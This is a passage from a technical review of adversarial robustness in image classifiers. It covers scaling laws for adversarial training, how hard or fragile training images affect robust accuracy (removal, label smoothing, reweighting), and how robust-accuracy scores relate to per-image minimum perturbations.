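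Size may still matter in large networks, because a larger one might generalize better from the same images. More data should also help. Schmidt and colleagues trained on different amounts of data from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and found that clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Xiong and colleagues call the number of extra images needed for robustness the sample complexity gap.

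### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much model size and training data each contribute to robustness. They adversarially trained eight networks of one family, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Because generative models could supply new images, nearly every image appeared only once in a run. The researchers also varied image quality, which they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). An FID of 0 would mean that the synthetic images are statistically the same as real ones.

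They fitted the loss on test images with a formula that has one term for model size, one for data and a floor:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ the FID. Poorer images raise the minimum loss and make additional images less useful. Bartoldson and colleagues converted the loss $L$ to accuracy under a PGD attack with a straight-line fit, $1.2575 - 0.7496L$. Accuracy under AutoAttack tends to be about one point lower.

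Guided by these fits, they trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million images and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, then a record. The table puts that network and some hypothetical ones into the formula:

| Case | Size term | Data term | Floor | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 73.71% network (best generator, FID 1.65) | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.6% |
| Ten times the parameters and images | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.561 | 77.8% |
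| Original size and number of images, perfect image quality | 0.059 | 0.099 | 0.480 | 78.0% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, perfect image quality | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

Using ten times the parameters and ten times the images takes about a hundred times the computation, and would make the model classify only around 420 more of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. Perfect synthetic images would give the same gain without any increase in scale. Reaching the predicted ceiling of about 90% accuracy under attack would require both perfect images and unlimited scale. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Their own record-setting model took a little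 over $10^{21}$ operations.

A larger network isn't always the best use of computation. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation but reached 71.59% with 79 million parameters by training on more images. Some images that seemed to need a larger network may therefore have needed more data.

The ceiling is less certain than the trend because it is extrapolated from networks that reach at most about 74% to networks that nobody can train. A more flexible formula, which the researchers fitted to all their data, has a floor of 0.52 with perfect images, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. Both formulas describe only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could have a lower floor.

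### What people saw in the attacked images

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacks change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore examined the 2,629 attacked images that their record network misclassified. Three people and GPT-4 each chose one of the ten classes for every image and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

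On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For instance, an image of a horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images no longer showed any clear object.

The three people were right on about 64% of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong. If they would also have been right on all 7,371 that it got right, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the ceiling predicted by their scaling law, and conclude that attacks of this size make the benchmark impossible to solve completely.

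The agreement between the two numbers is weaker support than it seems. All three judges belonged to the research team, and three people are too few for a precise estimate. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so the perturbation didn't cause some of their errors. The estimate of 90.46% also depends on the untested assumption about the other 7,371 images. The attacks were aimed at the network, not at people, so the figure doesn't measure human robustness.

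For fragile images, the count of 727 invalid images is more useful than the ceiling. The network classified 9,368 test images correctly before the attack and 7,371 under it, so 1,997 images were fragile and 632 were wrong from the start. Even if all the invalid images were fragile, they would make up only 36% of the fragile images. The people or GPT-4 could still recognise at least 1,270 of the fragile images after the attack. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%, which leaves most of the problem unsolved.

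### Where the records stand

Since 2024, the CIFAR-10 record has risen by only 1.57 points. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the best result on RobustBench was still 75.28%, which Amini and colleagues achieved with the same network architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' earlier record holder. The newest model on the whole leaderboard dated from 2024.

Amini and colleagues improved robustness without using a larger network or more images. Their method, MeanSparse, measures the average of each internal feature over the training set. When a new image produces a value close to that average, the network replaces the value with the average, which blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit. So at least some images were fragile for a reason that could be fixed without more parameters or data.

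Progress on ImageNet has been much faster. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a state-of-the-art accuracy of 38.61% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The best result is now 62.12%, a difference of about 2,350 images in a set of 10,000. According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard use no additional training data, so most of the gain must have come from architectures and training methods. For a large share of the images that seemed hopelessly fragile in 2022, the fragility was specific to the models of that time.

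### Larger models and visible changes

The results so far concern adversarial training and very small perturbations. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied visible changes, such as altered colours, overlaid geometric patterns, and the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They compared 36 existing models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. None of the attacks used the models' gradients.

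They measured the attack success rate, which for a single kind of change is the fragile share of correctly classified images. It fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. But larger models usually have more training data, so these two effects overlap. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated them, they got

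$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

By this estimate, ten times the data makes hardly any difference by itself, while ten times the parameters makes about 12 or 13 in every 100 correctly classified images robust. The benefit of more parameters may be somewhat greater, because larger models tend to classify more images correctly, including harder ones, and the calculation includes those images too.

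The 36 models differ in much more than size. For DINOv2-G, a model with 1.14 billion parameters trained on 142 million carefully selected images, the formula gives a success rate of about 20%, but the measured rate was 10.3%, the lowest of all the models. Models trained on about 155 times as much data had rates nearly as low. Careful selection of the images may explain DINOv2-G's low rate, but its effect can't be separated from that of the training method in this comparison.

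Zimmerli and colleagues kept the size of the network fixed in one experiment. An ordinary ResNet-50 did badly on images with geometric patterns, even faint ones. After further training on ImageNet pictures, half of them with such patterns, it became almost as robust to these patterns as people were. Many of its earlier failures were therefore due only to a lack of suitable training examples. The benefit carried over to patterns with new shapes, but not to new colours.

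People were more robust than any model in the comparison. Six volunteers classified over 93% of the images correctly at every strength, while even the best models classified only about 87% correctly under the strongest patterns. The comparison is rough because the volunteers saw only 25 images at each strength and chose from ten very different classes. Still, it suggests that the images remained recognisable and that the remaining errors are due to limitations of the models.

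### When every class is close to every image

Salvatore and colleagues argue that something about how models classify makes nearly all images fragile, in which case larger models may keep failing. For each class, they consider every possible input that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. People would recognise only a tiny fraction of these inputs as members of the class, and the rest look like noise.

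To explore such a region, they start with random noise and change it step by step until the network is confident. They repeat this many times and measure in how many directions the resulting images vary. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$, the effective number of dimensions is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This measure equals $k$ if the images vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others. It is about 10 for real CIFAR-10 images of one class, and about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the region that an ordinary network assigns to one class. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small perturbation is enough to push a cat image into the dog or ship region.

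Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had regions that were lower in dimension and further from random starting points. But even in the most robust networks, the average dimension was about 250, far more than the 10 dimensions of real images.

The dimension and the distance are not independent evidence, because the samples start as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the resulting images will still vary in nearly all of those directions, so the measured dimension partly reflects how close the region is. The correlation also doesn't show that high dimension causes fragility, since adversarial training may lower the dimension and raise robustness separately.

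Scale alone doesn't seem to remove the problem. CLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned images, but its region for "a photo of a cat" had about 2,650 dimensions at CIFAR-10's resolution. At CLIP's normal resolution, the regions had more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a meaningless string of letters gave about the same result as a real description. Untrained networks are vulnerable too. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that in many random convolutional networks, one tiny step along the gradient flips the output for any given image with a probability of at least 95%.

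If Salvatore and colleagues are right, images are normally fragile, and the question is why some become robust. Their measure can't answer that by itself because it describes whole classes, not individual images. It also doesn't explain the differences between classes very well. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the dog region had only 133 dimensions, among the fewest of any class, so attacks should rarely make the network classify cats as dogs. Yet Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest that similar animals are the main reason cats are so fragile.

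### Which images gain and which are lost

The scaling studies report how many images a network classifies robustly, but not which ones. When the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.69% to 73.71%, the number of robust images rose by 302. The newer network could have gained 302 images and lost none, or gained 600 and lost 298. If networks mostly rank images similarly by robustness, as Dong and colleagues found, the gains should be mainly among images whose minimum perturbation was already just under 8/255. An image that flips at 1/255 would then become robust only in a much better network.

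The clearest evidence about individual images comes from pruning, which makes a trained network smaller by removing many of its parameters. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruning hardly changed overall accuracy but consistently changed the predictions on a small set of images. They compared groups of pruned and unpruned networks to separate this effect from the variation between random seeds. The affected images were disproportionately atypical or noisy, and people also found them harder to classify.

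This suggests that networks use part of their capacity for rare images, which would fit the results on memorization. But most of the evidence concerns predictions on unperturbed images, not fragility. Hooker and colleagues also found that pruned networks were more sensitive to common corruptions, which is closer to fragility, but that result is an average over many images and doesn't show that the rare images in particular become fragile.

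Bartoldson and colleagues' eight networks would be well suited to a direct test of which images benefit from larger models, since they belong to one family and differ in size by a factor of about 50. One could measure the minimum perturbation of every test image on each network, with several seeds per size, and see which images move past 8/255 as the networks grow. If typical images become more robust and rare ones don't, adding parameters won't help the rare ones, which will need more images like them in the training data. If all the images become more robust together, a better model will be enough to protect most of the fragile ones.

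## What happens when fragile images are removed or down-weighted in training

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets, leaving the hardest images out of training often raised robust accuracy slightly, but it usually lowered accuracy on unperturbed images. The gain in robust accuracy disappeared in large networks and at small perturbation budgets. Keeping the hard images and softening their labels worked better than removing them, so the images can't be purely harmful to training.

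All of these experiments change the training set and measure robustness on the usual test set. They select images by hardness, measured by how late or unstably networks learn an image, or by how high their loss on it is. Hard images are often fragile, but the two groups are not identical.

### Leaving out the hardest images

Dong and colleagues removed more and more training images, starting with those that had the lowest learning stability, and adversarially trained a network from scratch each time. They also removed the same numbers of images at random, to separate the effect of losing low-stability images from that of having less data. They trained an 18-layer network with PGD and with TRADES, kept the most robust version from each run, and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255.

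With PGD training, Dong and colleagues could leave out the least stable 40% of CIFAR-10 (20,000 of its 50,000 images), 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny ImageNet and lose less than one percentage point of robust accuracy. Removing images at random quickly made the networks less robust.

Removing only the least stable 20% of CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy slightly:

| Training method and budget | Clean accuracy, all images | Clean accuracy, 20% removed | Robust accuracy, all images | Robust accuracy, 20% removed |
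|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 83.92% | 82.26% | 48.12% | 48.24% |
| PGD, 12/255 | 76.08% | 77.85% | 48.95% | 49.22% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 81.73% | 78.16% | 48.18% | 49.35% |
| TRADES, 12/255 | 76.56% | 73.53% | 45.40% | 46.85% |

The gains with PGD are 12 and 27 test images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. The gains with TRADES are larger, but for each additional image the network classified correctly under attack, it misclassified two or three more without an attack. Dong and colleagues themselves advise against using removal as a defence.

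The gain in robustness from removing the least stable 20% of training images shrank as a wide ResNet got deeper, and at 34 layers removing them reduced robustness. The large network evidently learned something useful from images that made smaller ones less robust.

Lee and colleagues, in their study of hard examples, found a larger gain with a 28-layer wide ResNet. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by how often the network misclassified them during training, then left out either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest:

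| Training images left out | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

After training without the hardest images, the network classified 156 more test images correctly under attack but 249 fewer when there was no attack. Removing the easiest images reduced its robustness but not its clean accuracy.

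Lee and colleagues also varied the number of images they removed. In these runs, the network trained on the whole set for 90 epochs, then on the remaining images for another 20. Robust accuracy rose until they had removed about 20% of the images, then started to fall. The benefit shrank with the perturbation budget. Removing the hardest 10% under PGD training raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at 8/255 and 0.7 at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.3 at 2/255. With TRADES, removing them helped only at 8/255.

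### Training on hard images alone

Liu and colleagues trained networks on only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each class, choosing the easiest images, the hardest or a random selection. After adversarial training at 8/255 on the hardest images, the network was barely more accurate under attack than guessing, which would give 10%. Changing the learning rate or optimiser, or training for three times as many epochs, made no real difference. Ordinary training on the hard images still produced a reasonably accurate classifier.

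Lee and colleagues ran a similar test at several budgets:

| Budget | Easiest 10,000: clean accuracy | Easiest 10,000: robust accuracy | Hardest 10,000: clean accuracy | Hardest 10,000: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

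In ordinary training, the hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest. In adversarial training at 8/255, networks trained on the hardest images had a robust accuracy below 10%, which a network could get by calling every image a cat. Lee and colleagues didn't balance the classes, so their hard set had few images of the easy classes, but training on Liu and colleagues' balanced set failed in the same way.

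Images that are useless alone may still help when a network also trains on easy ones. Liu and colleagues trained networks on the easiest 10,000 images, then the easiest 20,000, and so on up to the full training set. Each addition, including the last and hardest 10,000 images, made the network more robust if they stopped training early, but more images did not always help if they trained to the end.

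### The link with robust overfitting

That difference between stopping early and training to the end suggests that hard images contribute to robust overfitting, the drop in robust accuracy on test images late in training. Liu and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training set into ten groups by difficulty and tracked each group's loss during adversarial training. The loss on the easiest group fell first. Late in training, the loss on the hardest groups fell fastest, while the error on attacked test images rose.

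The timing alone doesn't prove that hard images cause robust overfitting, because the learning rate also drops late in training. Dong and colleagues' removal experiments are stronger evidence. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting vanished once they had removed the most unstable images, about 30% of the training set for PGD training and about 50% for TRADES. It persisted when they removed images at random. Ordinary overfitting usually gets worse with less data, so the improvement must come from which images they removed.

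Lee and colleagues tested whether the correct labels of hard images matter for robustness. They gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest training images, trained a network adversarially, and compared it with one trained on the correct labels and one trained without these images. At the end of training, the results were:

| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
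| Correct labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Left out | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Training on the fragile images with correct labels made the model hardly more robust than training on them with random labels, and leaving them out made it more robust than either, though correct labels clearly gave the best clean accuracy. By contrast, random labels on the 5,000 easiest images steadily reduced robust accuracy as training went on.

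Dong and colleagues suggest how training on an ambiguous image could reduce accuracy on another class. Suppose a blurred ship already looks a little like an aeroplane. An attack that pushes it towards "aeroplane" may add features that real aeroplanes have, and adversarial training then leads the network to associate those features with ships. Real aeroplanes then become harder to recognise, as apples could because of the unusual plate in CIFAR-100.

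To test this, they took an adversarially trained network and trained it further with attacks that all pushed images towards one chosen class. When the chosen class was "aeroplane", robust accuracy on aeroplanes fell more than when the attacks aimed at cars or ships, and the other two classes showed the same pattern. The effect nearly disappeared when they used only stably learned images. These results fit their explanation well, although the attacks in normal adversarial training don't all aim at one class.

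### A linear model of hard and easy images

Liu and colleagues also proved, for a linear classifier, that training on hard images gives worse results than training on easy ones. In their model, the images form several groups. The two class centres of group $k$ lie at $\pm r_k$ along a direction $\eta$ that all groups share, and every image has the same amount of random noise. A group with a small $r_k$ is hard because its classes overlap. If the classifier trains only on group $l$, its error under an $\ell_2$ attack with budget $\epsilon$ is

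$$\text{robust error} = \sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(\epsilon - r_k\, g(r_l)\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of test images in group $k$, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $g(r_l)$ measures how closely the learned direction matches $\eta$, where 1 is a perfect match. Hard training images give a worse match because the noise hides more of the difference between the classes.

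If the match is 0.9 after training on easy images and 0.5 after training on hard ones, the error rates on test images with $r_k = 2$ are 3.6% and 15.9% without an attack. An attack with a budget of 0.5 raises them to 9.7% and 30.9%, widening the gap from 12 to 21 points. The gap also widens under attack in another of Liu and colleagues' proofs. This may be why hard images matter more in adversarial training.

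The theorem applies only when there are far more dimensions than training images, so with the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image it covers at most about 70 images. It also compares training only on hard images with training only on easy ones, and does not cover mixtures. With so many more dimensions than images, the learned direction is close to a simple average of the training images, with the sign reversed for one class. Even in this model, keeping a few hard images in a mostly easy training set therefore improves the match, as long as their $r$ is more than half that of the easy images.

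For more general networks, Liu and colleagues extended Bubeck and Sellke's bound on the Lipschitz constant. They proved that the constant must be larger when a network closely fits harder training images or resists larger perturbations. They also estimated an upper limit on the constant for their trained networks. For perturbations of size 8/255, this upper limit was 39 times as high after training on the 10,000 hardest images as after training on the easiest. This is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because the theorem gives a lower limit on the constant.

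### Features that exist only in the training set

Lee and colleagues propose a different model, in which hard images lack the features that a robust classifier needs. They divide each image's features into three kinds. Robust features still indicate the correct class under attack, while an attack can reverse non-robust ones. A memorization feature is a detail that identifies one training image, so the network can use it to learn that image's label, but it helps little on new images.

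The next table gives the average strength of each feature in the direction of the correct class:

| Feature | Normal images | Hard images in the training set | New hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | $\eta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Non-robust | $\beta\eta$ | $\beta\eta$ | $\beta\eta$ |
| Memorization | 0 | $\eta$ | $\beta\eta$ |

An attack lowers every feature's strength by $\epsilon$, with $\beta\eta < \epsilon < \eta$. It therefore weakens features of strength $\eta$ but reverses those of strength $\beta\eta$. Adversarial training gives the non-robust features no weight and divides the weight between the other two in proportion to the numbers of normal and hard images. With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard images, the ratio is 4 to 1.

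On a new hard image, the memorization feature still points weakly to the correct class, so it improves clean accuracy. Under attack, it points to the wrong class and makes the prediction worse than a guess. This matches the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy in the pruning experiment.

The theorem also concludes that hard training images reduce robustness on normal images, but this part is much weaker. For $m$ normal and $n$ hard training images, robust accuracy on new normal images is

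$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi(\eta-\epsilon+t) + \Phi(\eta-\epsilon-t)\big], \qquad t = \frac{b\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}{m}$$

where $b$ is a constant that the classifier adds to its score. If $b$ is 0, so is $t$, and the number of hard images makes no difference. The proof assumes that $b$ is not 0, yet the two classes in the model are equally common and mirror images of each other, which gives a classifier no reason to favour either. Even with $b = 0.2$ and $\eta - \epsilon = 0.5$, adding 10,000 hard images to 40,000 normal ones lowers robust accuracy on normal images by only about 0.02 percentage points. The model can explain why hard images are no help against attacks, but not why they would noticeably harm the rest.

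Lee and colleagues trained one network with the 5,000 hardest images and another without them, then attacked both on those images. The network that had trained on them reached up to 100% accuracy, while the other scored 0%. With the 5,000 easiest images, a network did well even if it hadn't trained on them. Networks had to memorize the hard images, but those images may still contain robust features. A clear photograph of an ostrich would give the same result if the training set had no other ostriches to learn from.

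### Softer labels

Removing an image is an all-or-nothing decision, and Lee and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the cut-off. Their alternative, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), keeps every image but makes the labels of hard ones less certain. Normally, training pushes the network to give the labelled class a probability of 100%. DPLS lowers this target to

$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

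and divides the remainder equally among the other classes. The difficulty $s_i$ runs from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest and comes from the network's errors on unperturbed images in the first 90 epochs. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ is 0.5. The easiest image keeps a target of 100%, while the hardest gets 50% for its labelled class and about 5.6% for each of the other nine.

Lee and colleagues compared DPLS with removing the hardest 10% of images and with softening every label equally. After PGD training, robust accuracy at 8/255 was:

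| Dataset | No change | Hardest 10% removed | All labels softened equally | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

DPLS did best on every dataset, and on CIFAR-10 it left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%. Softening all labels by a similar average amount helped much less, so the benefit depends on treating hard images differently. The gain was smaller with stronger training methods. With one that also used a million synthetic images, DPLS raised robust accuracy from 57.26% to 57.81%.

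Lee and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five harder classes (birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs) and five easier ones. With PGD training, DPLS raised robust accuracy more on the harder classes (3.5 points) than on the easier ones (1.0 point).

Two older remedies for robust overfitting also put less emphasis on hard images, according to Liu and colleagues. Instance-adaptive training gives each image its own perturbation budget, with smaller budgets for hard images. Self-adaptive training mixes the network's own predictions into the labels and gives less weight to images with uncertain labels. In Liu and colleagues' test, the hardest tenth of the images had a weight of about 0.4, while the easiest had nearly 1.

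### Smaller weights for hard images

Liu and colleagues weighted each training image by the probability the network gave to the correct class when the image was under attack. In a fast form of adversarial training, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.48% to 46.15%. Mixing the network's average past predictions into the labels instead raised it to 51.17%. When they trained an already robust network further on additional images, the weights raised robust accuracy from 55.49% to 56.41%.

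When Lee and colleagues used the same weights in standard adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 51.81% to 21.93%, and clean accuracy from 86.75% to 25.91%. Perhaps an image that the network gets wrong at first receives so little weight that the network never learns it. This would be less of a problem in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the network had already trained for a while before the weights took effect. Lee and colleagues' own weights, based on difficulty over many epochs, worked much better, with 53.20% robust accuracy and 86.1% clean accuracy, though both were slightly lower than with DPLS.

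### Giving fragile images more weight

One might instead expect a network to need more practice on fragile images. GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) follows this idea. It counts the number of PGD steps $\kappa$ needed to change an image's prediction, up to a maximum of $K$, and gives the image the weight

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[1 + \tanh\big(5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)\Big]$$

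before rescaling the weights to average 1. With $K = 10$, an image that flips after 3 steps gets 0.98, one that flips after 5 gets 0.5, and one that needs all 10 gets less than 0.0001. (Dong and colleagues twice describe GAIRAT as favouring images far from the decision boundary, but the formula they give does the opposite.)

MART, a related method based on TRADES, puts more emphasis on images whose correct class gets a low probability. Dong and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with several attacks:

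| Attack | PGD training | GAIRAT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.07% | 59.51% | 52.56% | 53.81% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 51.04% | 59.33% | 51.75% | 53.39% |
| AutoAttack | 48.12% | 32.34% | 48.58% | 46.57% |
| Square Attack | 56.19% | 41.98% | 55.20% | 52.76% |
| RayS | 56.86% | 44.17% | 55.63% | 53.45% |

GAIRAT appears to add more than 7 points of robust accuracy when measured with PGD, but under AutoAttack it is almost 16 points worse than ordinary adversarial training. Square Attack, which uses only the network's scores, and RayS, which uses only the predicted class, both found many perturbations that PGD missed even with 1,000 steps. Neither attack uses gradients, so GAIRAT had made the gradients misleading without making the images robust. MART's apparent gain also turned into a loss, though a much smaller one.

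Hard images make PGD less reliable in ordinary adversarial training too. As Dong and colleagues removed the least stable images, the gap between a network's accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack shrank. They suspect that hard images of different classes lie so close together that the loss around them becomes too irregular for PGD to work well. When they added 500 unstable images to a set of 10,000 stable ones, the gap grew most if the new images came from both the aeroplane and ship classes, which can look alike.

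Reducing the influence of hard images in training can raise accuracy much more under PGD than under a stronger attack. On SVHN, DPLS, which takes this approach, raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, but under the stronger attack in Lee and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose only from 35.20% to 42.01%.

GAIRAT's failure, which other researchers also demonstrated, isn't clear evidence that networks shouldn't fit hard images, though Liu and colleagues treat it as such. GAIRAT gives almost no weight to the images that resist attack longest, so the network may have failed because it learned too little from them, rather than too much from the fragile ones. Milder reweighting can work, at least for whole classes, since DAFA used it to make the weakest class more robust while lowering the average only slightly.

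### Selecting a smaller training set

More recent research uses easy images to save computation. *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (2025) notes that relatively little research has examined data pruning for adversarial training, and that most pruning methods require a computationally intensive training run on the full dataset to decide which images to keep.

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, reduce this cost by scoring the images once and reusing the ranking for other networks. Their method, EasyCore, measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in each image:

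$$\text{AIGN}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\nabla_x L_t(x,y)\big\|_2$$

EasyCore keeps the images whose loss gradients have the smallest average length over $T$ epochs. Compared with other ways of choosing a subset, it raised robust accuracy by up to 7% in ordinary training and up to 5% with TRADES. However, most of those methods aim for high clean accuracy, so their worse performance under attack isn't surprising.

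EasyCore's advantage was on easy images. Ramesh and colleagues trained ordinary networks on either the easiest 60% of CIFAR-10 or a random 60%, then attacked them with a tenth of the usual budget. The network trained on easy images was more robust on the easy images in both the training and test sets. The networks remained much less robust on hard images than on easy ones.

### Whether the removed images are bad data

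Dong and colleagues call the images they removed "low-quality", but they identified them by the network's failures during adversarial training. An image can be hard because its label is wrong, because the training set has few similar images, or because the network is too small. An improvement after removing the image doesn't show which of these was the cause. Many of the least stable images looked ambiguous to Dong and colleagues, but they concluded that wrong labels were not the main problem.

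If fragile images were mislabelled or unrecognisable, they should be bad for ordinary training too. Dong and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into a stable and an unstable half with equal numbers of each class. After ordinary training, the network trained on the unstable half was more accurate on unperturbed test images than the one trained on the stable half. The unstable images must therefore contain a lot of correct information about their classes that adversarial training fails to use. Adversarial training can use more of it with larger networks or softer labels, since removal hurt Dong and colleagues' largest network and DPLS beat removal in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

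Part of the gain from removal may also come from changing the balance of classes. Lee and colleagues used four measures of difficulty to select the hardest 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With TRADES, removing them raised robust accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Removing the hardest 500 images of each class instead changed it by only −0.1 to +0.1 points, so most of the small gain depended on removing more images from the hard classes. This may also explain why the hardest images helped in Liu and colleagues' experiments with early stopping, if those subsets were class-balanced like their sets of 10,000.

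A likely reason is that a network trained on fewer difficult cat images classifies fewer ambiguous images as cats. This would improve results for dogs and other animals but worsen them for cats, the reverse of what DAFA does. Average robustness could then rise while robustness on the weakest class falls. Lee and colleagues report results by class for DPLS but not for removal, so it isn't known whether this happened.

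Subtracting robust from clean accuracy in Lee and colleagues' main experiment gives the number of fragile test images, meaning those the network classified correctly only without an attack. There were 3,539 for the network trained on all 50,000 images and 3,134 for the network trained without the 10,000 hardest. Of that drop of 405, only 156 came from a net gain in robust images, and the other 249 came from a net increase in images misclassified even without an attack. DPLS reduced the number of fragile images by only 229, but 223 of that was a net gain in robust images.

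## What a dataset's robustness score says about its images

A model's robust accuracy is the share of images whose minimum perturbation is larger than the budget. Two models with very different sets of minimum perturbations can have the same score, and the ranking of two models can change with the budget. Changing the images' contrast or resolution can also change the score a lot, even if the pictures are no harder to recognise.

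### From minimum perturbations to a score

For $N$ test images with minimum perturbations $d(x_i)$, robust accuracy at a budget of $\epsilon$ is

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{i : f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } d(x_i) > \epsilon\}\big| = a\,\big(1 - F(\epsilon)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the clean accuracy, and $F(\epsilon)$ is the share of correctly classified images whose minimum perturbation is at most $\epsilon$. For the record-holding model on CIFAR-10, $F(8/255)$ is 19.6%. Some researchers exclude misclassified images, which would raise the model's score from 75.28% to 80.4%.

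Calculating $R$ at every budget gives a curve that starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. A published score is one point on this curve. Suppose two models classify every unperturbed image correctly. In model A, every image flips at 10/255. In model B, half of the images flip at 4/255 and the other half at 16/255. Their scores are:

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
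| 3/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 50% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 50% |
| 20/255 | 0% | 0% |

At 8/255, model A looks twice as robust as model B, and at 12/255 it looks useless. The average minimum perturbation doesn't separate them either, because it is 10/255 for both. In general, the average is the area under the curve divided by the clean accuracy,

$$\text{mean of } d = \frac{1}{a}\int_0^\infty R(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

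and two curves can cross and still have the same area.

Model A's score at 8/255 is also less stable, because the minimum perturbations for all its images are close to the budget. If every minimum perturbation shrank by a quarter, model A's score would drop from 100% to 0%, while model B's would stay at 50%.

### Distributions measured with a verifier

To see what the curves of real networks look like, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured each image's critical epsilon, the largest perturbation size at which a verifier can prove that the label stays the same. They searched 200 sizes between 0.001 and 0.399 using a form of binary search that tests two sizes at each step. Binary search works here because a proof at one size also holds for every smaller size, and a perturbation that changes the label at one size is also allowed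 at every larger size.

The search took about 12 queries and three and a half hours of processor time per image. At that rate, checking a single network on all 10,000 MNIST test images would take about four years of processor time. Bosman and colleagues therefore used 100 training images and 100 test images for each of 12 small, ordinarily trained MNIST networks.

Two of these networks behave much like models A and B. The next table gives their results on the training images they classified correctly:

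| | "net" | "relu_4_1024" |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest threshold | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Average threshold | 0.042 | 0.073 |
| Robust at a budget of 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| Robust at a budget of 0.04 | 49% | 66% |

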